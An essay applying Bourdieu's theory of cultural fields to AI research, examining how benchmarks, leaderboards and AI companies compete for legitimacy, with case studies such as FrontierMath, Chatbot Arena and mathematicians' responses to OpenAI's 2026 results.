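# Bourdieu's field of cultural production as a model of how AI labs, benchmarks and safety norms compete for legitimacy

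## Bourdieu's model of a field and how to test it

Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) was a French sociologist who studied how artists, writers and scientists gain standing. He used the term field for a social space in which people and organisations compete for a kind of recognition that its members value. The resources they hold set their positions in the field. Painters compete for a place in the history of painting, and physicists for the credit of a discovery. Money and politics influence these contests without wholly deciding them. Bourdieu called this partial independence relative autonomy, the degree to which members of a field judge work by their own criteria rather than those of the market, the state or another outside power. The opposite is heteronomy, where success follows sales or political favour.

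Artificial intelligence resembles such a field in some ways. Companies and researchers compete for test scores, publications and reputations for responsibility, as well as for customers. The largest competitors are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Capability research is work to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research is work to reduce the harm they may do, including alignment, the attempt to make them act as intended. Bourdieu's model might explain how safety research gains or loses prestige relative to capability research. It might also fail, because Bourdieu died before any of these companies existed and based the model on novelists, painters and academics, who did not need billions of dollars to do their work.

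Sociology took the word "field" from physics by way of psychology, according to Politika's *Field*, an encyclopedia entry on the concept. Bourdieu likened a field to both a magnetic field and a battlefield, according to the textbook chapter *Fields of Cultural Production*, because a person's position in it shapes what he or she can do and members fight to change those positions.

### How French writers left their patrons and turned against the market

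Through the Middle Ages and long afterwards, the Church and the aristocracy decided what art was for. *The Market of Symbolic Goods* (Bourdieu 1985, first published in French in 1971) describes how artists and writers slowly freed themselves from this control. The process began in fifteenth-century Florence, where artists claimed the right to make their own rules about form and style. Absolute monarchs and the Church of the Counter-Reformation then delayed it for two centuries.

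It resumed as more people bought books and pictures. These buyers gave writers a modest living that no patron controlled, and a writer could set their approval against a patron's. There were also more professional writers, artists and dealers, and more institutions and people able to grant recognition, including academies, salons, publishers and theatre managers. In the eighteenth century publishers took over from patrons, although for a time they relied on subscriptions that came largely through authors' connections with those patrons.

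In the nineteenth century the market itself began to constrain writers. Primary schooling produced new classes of readers, and daily newspapers published serial novels for them, which writers turned out by almost industrial methods. Authors freed from aristocratic patrons now had to please anonymous buyers, whose wishes reached them through sales figures and pressure from publishers. Bourdieu calls this new liberty "purely formal". In his view, the Romantic picture of the artist as a free and disinterested creator was a reaction to this pressure, and from 1830 literary society withdrew into indifference towards the people who bought books. His evidence is largely that advertising for books and a middle-class public arrived together with the rejection of middle-class taste. That timing fits his explanation but does not rule out others, such as a change in philosophical ideas that would have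 reached writers anyway.

The break was sharpest under the Second Empire (1852–1870), when Gustave Flaubert and Charles Baudelaire rejected both the respectable literature of authors close to high society and "social art", which served a political cause. *The Rules of Art* (Bourdieu, 1996) tells this history with Flaubert as the central figure. As Politika explains, writers had to win their independence from the market, but painters had to win theirs from the state, because its Académie des Beaux-Arts controlled entry to the Salon, the official exhibition, until the middle of the century. A useful question about any field is therefore whom its members had to break with.

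### Restricted and large-scale production

The break left two kinds of production side by side. Restricted production is work that producers make chiefly for other producers, who are both its audience and its competitors. One example is an experimental poem read mostly by poets. Large-scale production is work for the widest possible public, and its success depends on the market. Bourdieu quotes a French television writer who had written some twenty novels, wanted only to be easily read by as many people as possible, and left masterpieces to others. The writer had won two literary prizes, one from the Académie française, so official honours do not always go to work that writers make for each other.

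Bourdieu warns that the two kinds are only the ends of a scale. The works in between include avant-garde works on their way to acceptance, plays that the academies already approve, written for a prosperous audience, and popular versions of difficult books. Makers of popular work also borrow techniques from the serious art of a generation earlier. Those who make restricted work depend on schools to train people who can understand it, and without such people they may have no audience except one another.

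Restricted producers increasingly argue with one another about technique. In painting, Bourdieu's clearest case, the Impressionists dropped storytelling, later painters dropped naturalism, and eventually painters were questioning what a painting is. Outsiders could no longer follow. This shows the field's autonomy, but autonomy doesn't guarantee quality. Bourdieu writes of "mutual admiration societies" of artists and critics, and says that even in science the peer group is often only a clique.

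### Who has the power to consecrate

Consecration is when a person or body with authority marks a work or its producer as legitimate. Examples include prizes, elections to an academy, invitations to a congress, publication in a scientific review and mentions by contemporaries. The worth of each depends on the standing of whoever grants it, so those who consecrate also compete for recognition.

Sometimes one body has held nearly all of this power. In the seventeenth century, under the painter Charles Le Brun, the Académie Royale de Peinture forbade anyone to teach art elsewhere or to practise without being a member. For 25 years, only the Académie could carry out state commissions for painting and sculpture. The people who judged painters therefore also controlled their training and much of their income. Power later spread to various academies, museums, schools, galleries and reviews, which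 disagreed with one another. In 1824 Louis-Simon Auger denounced Romanticism before the Académie française as a new literary schism, and the novelist Stendhal cheerfully repeated the accusation in his pamphlets.

An attack can even create the group it targets. A traditionalist critic coined *nouveau roman* ("new novel") as an insult for novels from one publisher, Éditions de Minuit. The novelists had little else in common, but Bourdieu describes how they adopted the name and came to think of themselves as a school, with a programme, chosen ancestors and its own critics.

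The competing authorities also work at different speeds. Avant-garde critics depend on discovering people early and fear missing someone. Schools and universities are slow, and usually make an author a classic only after death. Living writers resent this, and Bourdieu reads their attacks on the university as a sign that they accept its verdicts, since otherwise they would not complain of being left out. But if praise and attack both count as recognition, hardly anything a writer says could count against the theory. Indifference still could, because an institution has little power to consecrate producers who neither seek its approval nor bother to criticise it.

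### Capital, conversion and the profits of disinterestedness

For Bourdieu, capital is any resource that gives power in a field. Economic capital is money and assets, cultural capital is skill and credentials, and social capital is connections. Symbolic capital is recognition or prestige, which gives its holder credibility and authority. Conversion is the exchange of one kind of capital for another, as when a scientist's reputation attracts investment.

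People convert capital when they change field or discipline. Drawing on work by the sociologists Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins, Bourdieu argues that this partly explains how psychology developed in Germany at the end of the nineteenth century. The university job market encouraged physiologists to look elsewhere, and philosophy, which then had lower status, gave them room to start something new. They brought the prestige and methods of physiology with them. People who make such moves usually feel them as a calling, and Bourdieu suspects that many are also the best available use of the training they already have.

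Some conversions are risky. Prestige among writers depended on seeming not to want money, so a writer who cashed it in too openly would lose some of it. The writer Arthur Cravan joked that if he were as glorious as the novelist Paul Bourget, he would appear in music halls every night in a G-string and make a great deal of money. The joke works because everyone can see that the act would damage his glory.

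For the same reason, disinterestedness can be rewarded. A poet loses standing with other poets by visibly chasing sales and gains it by turning them down. That standing may bring money years later, once schools and publishers have made the poems classics. Politika describes this as a reversed economy, in which quick profit is at odds with lasting consecration. Bourdieu had used the same image in the title of a 1983 essay, *The Field of Cultural Production, or: The Economic World Reversed*. Artists need money to live on in the meantime. Édouard Manet, whose paintings overturned the academic style, had a private income.

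Bourdieu (1991), in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, held that people mostly act from a trained feel for the game, without cynical calculation, and that believing in what they do is a condition of entry. Applying the model to people therefore does not mean calling them hypocrites. Bourdieu (1988) said that he always spoke of a "specific interest", one that exists only within a given field, and called the idea a deliberate and provisional reductionism. He wanted to put questions about interest to people who claimed to have none. Interest may not be their only motive, so finding that a principled act brought someone prestige does not establish why they did it.

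### How science differs from art

Scientists also compete for recognition. In *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès*, Bourdieu (1975) defined the scientific field as a competition for a monopoly of scientific authority, which is both technical ability and social power. Unusually, producers in this field tend to have no clients except their competitors. These competitors can test the work, as when a physicist repeats a rival's experiment, while a novelist who dislikes a rival's book cannot show that it is false. In a later version of the paper, *El campo científico*, Bourdieu (1976) added that competitors are the people least inclined to accept a result without discussion and examination. Scientists also cannot make their names just by being different from their predecessors, as an artist might hope to, because a new theory has to account for what the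 old one got right.

Scientists guard this arrangement. Bourdieu takes an example from a 1961 article by the physicist Fred Reif. Some physicists, in a hurry to establish their claims, had announced discoveries in the *New York Times*. In response, the editor of the American physicists' official journal said it would reject papers whose content the daily press had already printed. Scientists who bypassed colleagues to appeal to the general public were discredited. Reif also noticed that scientists are nearly always upset when someone else publishes a result they were about to reach, even though the problem is as interesting as it was the day before, because they had wanted to give others the answer as well as to know it.

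Bourdieu divides scientific capital, or authority in science, into the recognition that competent peers grant for solving problems and the authority that an institution delegates, most often through the educational system. A mathematician who proves a hard theorem gains peer recognition, while a department head who decides which mathematicians get posts has institutional authority, even without recent results of their own. In practice the two are hard to separate. Success with peers leads over time to positions of power, which can be used against newcomers with better ideas. A title also makes its holder seem more able, so colleagues never judge the work entirely by itself. Bourdieu argues that the less autonomous a science is, the more institutional authority passes for authority earned through scientific work.

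Those with the most capital can also influence what counts as good science. In Bourdieu's example, the heads of large social research organisations presented big random surveys and statistical analysis as the proper method for everyone, and this method required a large organisation with money, equipment and staff. The surveys may still have been good science, but he argues that a dispute over method is also a dispute over whose resources will be worth most. Applied to AI, his argument implies that a company with more computing power than anyone else has an interest in favouring research that needs it.

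Science has its own version of large-scale production. Some experts offer their services to governments or other powers, while others avoid their colleagues' criticism by addressing the public directly and then try to use that fame in scientific debate. Bourdieu expects this most in disciplines whose results outsiders badly want, above all in the social sciences, because people in power care what anyone says about power.

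### Why self-interested competition could still yield truth

Bourdieu argued that there can be good reason to believe scientific results even when scientists' choices are partly strategies for winning recognition. He also rejected the older picture in which true ideas win by their own force. In an autonomous science, only a scientist's competitors can give recognition, and they have the incentive, training and instruments to find mistakes. The scientist can therefore succeed only with work that survives their attacks, and has to use every available method to produce it. Two contradictory answers cannot both last, so one eventually loses. This process works even if the scientists' motives are entirely selfish, and Bourdieu compares it to a republic whose citizens are virtuous because virtue is in their interest.

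Bourdieu says this happens only under certain conditions. Scientists must be able to communicate and must need the same recognition from the same people. Experiments must be open to expert witnesses, as they became in the seventeenth century, when natural philosophers distanced themselves from the alchemists' secrecy. And nobody may use power from outside science to settle a dispute. Astronomers of Copernicus's time had to demand "mathematics for mathematicians" because the Church could still overrule them. The argument also implies that competitors must have access to research instruments and to each other's work, although Bourdieu does not draw this out. He lists control over instruments and publication among the ways a science selects its members. Competitors who cannot obtain the instruments or see the work cannot refute it, so their rivalry no longer gives anyone a reason to trust the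 result.

An older explanation, from the American sociologist Robert Merton, is that science is reliable because the profession teaches scientists to be honest, through shared norms such as disinterestedness and organised scepticism. His theory explains much ordinary conduct as well as Bourdieu's does, since a researcher who checks a rival's result out of duty does the same thing as one who checks it out of ambition. The theories make different predictions about dutiful work that brings no reward, such as repeating a finding that everyone already believes. If scientists are guided by norms, somebody will do this work, but if they are guided by recognition, few will unless a journal or a funder starts to reward it.

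Bourdieu himself points to a limit on his argument. Members of a field share assumptions so basic that nobody thinks to dispute them, and people must accept them to enter the field. Competition can correct errors that competitors disagree about, but it doesn't protect against an error they all share.

### Measuring autonomy

Bourdieu gives two indicators of how autonomous a field is. The first is its members' power to set their own criteria for making and judging work. An observer can look for this in the reasons members give for their verdicts, and in what happens to people who appeal to outsiders, like the physicists who went to the newspapers. The second is members' ability to turn outside demands into problems of their own. Early students of probability, for instance, recast questions from law and commerce as mathematics.

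The other indicator, which Bourdieu thought the best one, is the gap between recognition by peers and success with the public. He put no number on it. Turning the gap into a rank correlation is this reference's own step. Rank a set of works twice, once by the esteem of peers and once by sales, and compute

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of works and d is the difference between a work's two ranks. Statisticians call this Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and it lies near 0 when they have no consistent relation.

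Suppose that novelists in two imaginary countries each rank five novels from 1 to 5, and that the novels sell as follows.

| Novel | Rank by peers | Sales rank, first country | d² | Sales rank, second country | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 36 | | 2 |

In the first country the correlation is 1 − (6 × 36)/(5 × 24), or −0.8. Novelists there admire the books that sell badly, and Bourdieu takes this wide gap between admiration and sales as a sign of autonomy. In the second country the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24), or 0.9, so there is hardly any gap.

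Novelists in the second country may take their opinions from the market, but the figure of 0.9 could have other explanations. Readers and novelists may both have noticed that A is the best book and E one of the weaker ones, or the public may buy what novelists praise. Telling these explanations apart requires further evidence, such as the order of events. If a film adaptation tripled the sales of E and novelists then began to think better of it, the case for dependence on the market would be much stronger.

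A strongly negative correlation also needs careful interpretation. If novelists despised whatever sold, their ranking would be the sales list reversed, so their judgments would still depend on the market. Bourdieu noticed that artists sometimes treat worldly failure as a promise of later salvation, and he thought that setting culture against money was another way of admitting money's power. A small sample can also produce a strongly negative correlation by chance. Five novels can fall into 120 different sales orders, and eight of these give −0.8 or lower, a probability of about one in fifteen. The correlation is best used with the other indicator, as a reason to examine more closely how the members of a field reach their verdicts.

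### Three questions for each case

Applying the model to a particular case means asking three questions. One is who judges the work. The judges may be competitors able to refute it, an institution with delegated authority, customers, or the state. Sometimes no group has final authority, and then the activity may belong to what the sociologist Gil Eyal calls a space between fields.

Another question is what recognition can be exchanged for. Peer esteem may bring a job, a grant, investment or influence over a law, or it may bring nothing outside the group that grants it. This matters particularly for safety research. If a company can turn a reputation for safety into customers or political goodwill, it has a reason to fund safety research whatever its leaders believe, and also a reason to prefer research that outsiders notice.

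The last question is who can withhold the means of working. This question is often in the background of Bourdieu's history because a traditional writer such as Flaubert, who needed paper and time, owned the means of production, as Bourdieu puts it, and invested only cultural capital. But art forms differ in what they cost, and Bourdieu saw that radio, television, cinema and scientific research were turning independent producers into salaried employees of large organisations. An employee can lose access to the equipment even if every competent colleague admires them.

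## Benchmarks and leaderboards: who decides which AI system is best

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Leaderboards rank systems by these scores. Customers, journalists and other researchers rely on both to judge which system is best. In Bourdieu's terms, a top score consecrates a model roughly as a prize consecrates a novel. But benchmark organisers have to accept whichever system scores highest, whereas a prize jury can choose any novel it likes. The organisers use their judgement beforehand, when they choose the tasks and the scoring rule. Once the models have been tested, companies choose which scores to publish.

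*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) draws on Bourdieu's idea of autonomy in a history of AI benchmarks. Treating a benchmark score as an act of consecration goes further than the paper does, and Bourdieu never wrote about benchmarks.

### How a test produces a score

Benchmark designers start with an ability they want to measure. They collect tasks that should require it, run the model on them, mark the answers by a rule and average the marks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are word problems from school mathematics, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one. Designers have to prevent contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data, because a model that has seen the answers can score well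 from memory.

Any two published scores are hard to compare because testers make many small choices that can change the result. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* includes the wording of the instructions to the model among them.

Chance also affects benchmark scores. AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students that AI companies use as a benchmark, has 30 questions. If a model can answer 80% of all questions of this kind, the standard error of its score on 30 of them is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about seven percentage points, so its score will quite often be seven points too high or too low. A three-point lead over a rival amounts to one question. Yet Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

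Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to see whether the tests measured what their designers said they measured. About 78% of the papers defined the ability in question, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so some 59% of the papers relied on a contested definition or gave none. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the test measured the intended ability. AIME shows how a test can fall short. Students sit it without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. A test may still be sound if its designers never made the case for it, so the review is better evidence that designers are lax about justifying their tests than that the tests are worthless.

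### What a high score can be exchanged for

For an academic, a high benchmark score can lead to a publication. Koch and Peterson found that state-of-the-art results gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for acceptance at the main machine-learning conferences. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that people generally use "state of the art" to mean the models with the best benchmark scores.

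A company gains more from a record score. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists praise, downloads, citations and institutional trust among the rewards for beating the previous best. It adds that journalists use leaderboards to report on AI progress, and that the European Union's AI Act makes accuracy testing a condition for selling high-risk systems. The clearest case of prestige being converted into money followed the 2012 ImageNet competition in image recognition, which three researchers from Toronto won by a wide margin. Within months Google bought the small company they had formed, for a price the journalist Cade Metz put at $44 million.

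Nobody has measured how much money a given score brings. Branford and Kraft argue from examples and political philosophy, and a customer who picks the top-ranked model may be responding to the ranking or to a trial of the model itself. There is some evidence that a test can keep its prestige after experts have found serious faults in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and said that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) studied the release announcements of 2025 and found that more than 60% of all mentions of the exam came after that report. The criticism may have put off some companies, but others kept citing the exam.

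### How shared tests reorganised AI research

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced the first formal tests, and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. In their account, early AI researchers had no agreed way to settle an argument. From 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried to imitate human problem-solving, John McCarthy worked from formal logic, and Frank Rosenblatt built artificial neural networks, which loosely resemble brain cells. Their computers could handle only toy problems, so no group could show that another was wrong.

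The main funder was the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. It gave a few leading researchers large grants with few conditions, starting with $2.2 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1963. Some of its managers lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched for whether the speakers seemed nervous and the other grant-holders seemed bored. In the late 1980s the field's best-known commercial products disappointed their buyers, and much of the funding ended.

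These researchers had a great deal of autonomy, since they set their own problems and even helped DARPA plan its programmes. Bourdieu thought a science also needs competitors who can test each other's results, but these researchers had none.

In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, had a small budget for speech recognition and wanted to know what the money achieved. He proposed a contest in which each team would build a program to transcribe new recordings. The most accurate would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University's program used hand-written rules, while the company BBN's program used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates the most probable words from examples of recorded speech. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but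 BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won easily.

The contests were open to outsiders, since entrants did not have to share anyone's theory of intelligence and DARPA invited industrial laboratories to compete with universities. The contests also made progress easy to see, because a large jump in the best score meant that someone had found something new. Not everyone liked them, and one speech researcher complained that it was like being in first grade again.

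Koch and Peterson regard this history as a challenge to Bourdieu. He held that scientists produce knowledge when they set their own rules, yet AI advanced fastest after its researchers let a military agency choose their problems and define success. The challenge is real but affects only part of his theory. DARPA chose the task, but it had to give the grant to whichever program made the fewest errors, even one that respected experts despised. This gave researchers a way to refute each other, which the early history of AI suggests may matter more for reliable results than control of their own agenda, which they had lost.

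### How the field narrowed

For about 25 years after the first contests, several families of methods did well in turn. Researchers valued accuracy, but also methods that learned from few examples, that people could interpret, or that came with mathematical guarantees. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so methods that needed few examples got credit for it.

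The ImageNet contest of 2012 changed this. Entrants had to identify the objects in photographs, and could train their programs on more than a million labelled images. The Toronto team's neural network, AlexNet, had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. Its design was close to that of LeNet, which Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but AlexNet was much larger. LeNet had about 10,000 parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, and AlexNet had 60 million. The team had trained it on graphics chips made for video games.

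From 2013 the number of papers on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, rose steeply. The number on each rival method stayed roughly level while the whole field grew. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. If only a record score would get a paper published, the safest plan was to improve the current best system slightly, usually by making it bigger. Tables of scores replaced learning curves. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an award speech to compare deep learning to alchemy, because nobody understood well why it worked. LeCun replied that rejecting a working method for lack of a theory is like looking for lost keys only under the street light.

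The counts of papers show that the field narrowed, but not that benchmarks caused it, since a method that removes so many errors would have attracted researchers anyway. The interviews are better evidence that benchmarks played a part. A senior scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement in the score, while a new idea might bring none. Koch and Peterson's account stops in 2021. Since then, companies have also made large gains by training models through trial and error to reason at length before answering, so making networks bigger is no longer the only way to improve them.

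### Who writes, funds and wins the tests

Bourdieu argued that researchers seek the most recognition for their work under the existing rules, and also promote the "mode of price setting", or way of valuing work, that favours the resources they own. He saw this in quarrels over who deserves credit for a discovery. The person who first noticed a phenomenon says that observation counts most, and the person who explained it says that theory does. No neutral judge can settle such a quarrel, he argued, because the people who would judge it are also parties to it. If this argument holds for AI, companies with a lot of data and computing power will write tests, pay for tests and favour the ones that suit them.

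Baack and colleagues provide the best evidence on who writes benchmarks. They collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025, and recorded where each benchmark's authors worked.

| Benchmarks used by | Authors in industry, all benchmarks | Authors in industry, benchmarks from 2025 | Authors in academia, all benchmarks | Authors in academia, benchmarks from 2025 |
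|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 developers | 43.9% | 49.3% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| Western developers | 52.3% | 64.5% | 38.2% | 27.9% |
| Chinese developers | 42.6% | 46.2% | 42.8% | 45.4% |

Industry's share is growing, most of all in the West. Developers reported their own models' scores on 36 of the 231 benchmarks that they had helped to write, and OpenAI alone cited ten that it had created. None of the 231 tested safety, which companies tend to cover in more technical documents that fewer people read.

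Those 36 are still only 16% of the total, and examiners wrote AIME 2025, the test that appeared in the most announcements, for school students. A company doesn't need to write a test to influence what counts as success, because it can choose among existing ones. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single announcement. Developers also relabel tests. LiveCodeBench describes a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used the test presented it that way, while others called it a test of "reasoning" or even of cost-efficient intelligence. GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark, is a set of difficult science questions written for safety research, to help people study how to supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot easily check. Companies now cite it as evidence of their models' knowledge.

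AI companies may choose different benchmarks, and keep adopting new ones, to influence which abilities count as valuable, but there are also more ordinary explanations. Companies sell different products, which need different tests. Tests also stop being useful once every model scores near the maximum, and new abilities, such as planning a long task, need new tests.

Branford and Kraft argue that leaderboards often reflect access to resources as much as ingenuity. A small group working on a language with few speakers may do excellent research that no prominent leaderboard records. They are right that such work goes unrewarded, but the success of rich companies does not by itself show that the rules favour them unfairly, since an expensive system may simply be better. Cases where a company had some influence over the test are stronger evidence of unfairness.

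### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The research organisation Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write them and kept most of them unpublished, to keep them out of models' training data. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved over 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until the release of o3, and OpenAI had given only a verbal promise not to train its model on the problems.

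Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, replied in January 2025 that the organisation had made a mistake by not being more open, and that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership earlier. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, but said Epoch AI was holding back a separate set to check the results. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath in developing o3 and had downloaded the problems only long after it had finalised the training data.

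No evidence has appeared that OpenAI broke its promise, and Branford and Kraft go further than the facts support when they conclude that behaviour of this kind invalidates the idea of AI evaluation. The more modest complaint is that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see its contents, while its rivals could do neither and did not know about the arrangement. In Bourdieu's account, competitors' attacks make a result worth believing, but OpenAI's competitors had no way to test this one.

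In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of OpenAI's o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have given its model more computing time in December and had used a different selection of problems. OpenAI staff said they had adjusted the public version for speed and everyday use. Both scores may be correct, because they describe different systems tested under different conditions, but most people had heard only the December score.

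### Meta's Llama 4 results

The second dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI system a strength s and sets the probability that system A beats system B at

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win 75% of the votes. The organisers choose the strengths that best fit all the results, so a win against a strong opponent raises a score more than a win against a weak one.

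In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place. The public version came in around 32nd when the organisers added it. The organisers said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and Meta answered that it experiments with many customised versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 LeCun, by then Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that Branford and Kraft quote that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can enter a different model for each test without training any of them on the questions.

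Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site in the month before the release. An unannounced policy let a few companies do this and publish only the score they liked best. If 27 versions were equally good and chance gave their measured scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be, on average, about 20 points above the true level. New votes after the release would gradually remove this error, but the company would still have learned from 27 attempts what the site's visitors like.

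The same companies also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google got 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models that anyone can download shared 29.7%. When they raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that the site showed their own model less often than those of larger companies. The organisers replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others.

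A simpler theory explains part of this as well as Bourdieu's does. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) cites the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that people who know how they will be assessed start to work on the measure instead of the thing it stands for. This explains why Meta tuned a model to please voters, without any theory of prestige. But it applies equally to every competitor, so it cannot explain why a few large companies had dozens of private attempts when others did not know they could ask. Bourdieu's theory is useful here because the organisers depended on well-known models to attract visitors, which gave the companies that owned those models some power over the terms of the contest.

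### Different measures, different winners

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even when no one's conduct is in dispute. Branford and Kraft mention research on medical tests, where the choice of scoring rule alone can cause people to miss rare cases of a disease.

Suppose one patient in a hundred is ill. A program that labels every patient healthy is right 99% of the time but finds no one who is ill. Another program finds the ill patient but also labels five healthy ones ill, so it is right 95% of the time. The first program comes first on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy and last on one that ranks by the share of ill patients found.

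Guessing raises a similar problem for language models. A model that does not know an answer can guess or say so, and which of two models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Take two imaginary models and 100 questions. Model A answers 60 correctly, guesses wrongly on 24 and admits that it does not know the other 16. Model B answers only 40 correctly, but it guesses wrongly on just 3 and admits that it does not know the other 57. If each correct answer earns one point and each wrong one costs c points, the scores are

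A: 60 − 24c

B: 40 − 3c

A and B are equal when c = 20/21, or about 0.95. Someone who wants quiz ideas and will check them anyway can set c near zero and should choose A. A nurse who looks up doses should set c far above one and choose B. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers in effect sets c at zero for everybody, whether or not anyone intends to favour a particular company.

### Whether a score is more than prestige

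The main objection to treating benchmarks as consecration is that a score also measures what a system can do. Admiration does not make a program transcribe speech more accurately, and the program that won in 1987 got more words right than its competitors. On this view, companies gain prestige from high scores mostly because their systems are good, and sociology adds little to that explanation.

Good evidence supports the objection. As the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* explains, the basic method is to let developers do anything they like with the training data and then rank their models on separate test data. Critics have long warned that years of competition on the same test questions would make the rankings meaningless. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this in 2019, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*,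 by collecting new photographs in the same way as the original ones. Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had led on the old test generally led on the new one too. That result concerns image recognition, where contamination was a smaller danger than it is for language models that learn from much of the internet.

In *Science of Science and Reflexivity* (2004), Bourdieu argued that science can reach truths that outlast the circumstances of their discovery, provided that competitors have both a motive and the means to check one another's results. AI companies certainly have the motive, but whether they have the means varies from test to test. Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model, so a false claim will soon embarrass the company that made it. When the questions are private, or the developer has not released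 the model it tested, outsiders have to take the score on trust, and its credibility depends much more on the standing of whoever announces it.

Bourdieu's theory helps explain why some abilities have well-known tests and others don't, because companies get headlines for accuracy in mathematics and programming but seldom for a system's readiness to say "I don't know". The theory does not explain why larger networks make fewer errors, which is a fact about networks and data that the technical explanation covers well enough.

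## AI labs seeking recognition from mathematicians in 2026

AI companies help write the benchmarks that rank their models, but mathematicians had their own standards long before those companies existed. Research papers in mathematics take years of training to follow, and hardly anyone outside the profession reads them. Other mathematicians decide whether a paper is correct and whether it matters. By Bourdieu's indicators, this makes mathematics one of the most autonomous fields. In 2026 OpenAI presented mathematicians with hundreds of results from a model that those outside the company could not use.

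### How OpenAI approached the mathematicians

OpenAI's early results led to complaints about its conduct. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported the accusations and the company's reply that it took responsibility for its results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. One critic, Fournier-Facio, wanted the profession to hold OpenAI to the same standards. The two sides disagreed about whether the company had met them, but neither proposed different ones.

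On 28 August OpenAI began training a new internal model. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other open problems. The Navier–Stokes result led to a priority dispute with another group that had used AI. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it had offered to publish at the same time and to recognise the other group's priority. It denied seeing the group's work before its release, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the group's use of OpenAI products had helped improve its models. Willison thought OpenAI had seen a chance to demonstrate its latest model.

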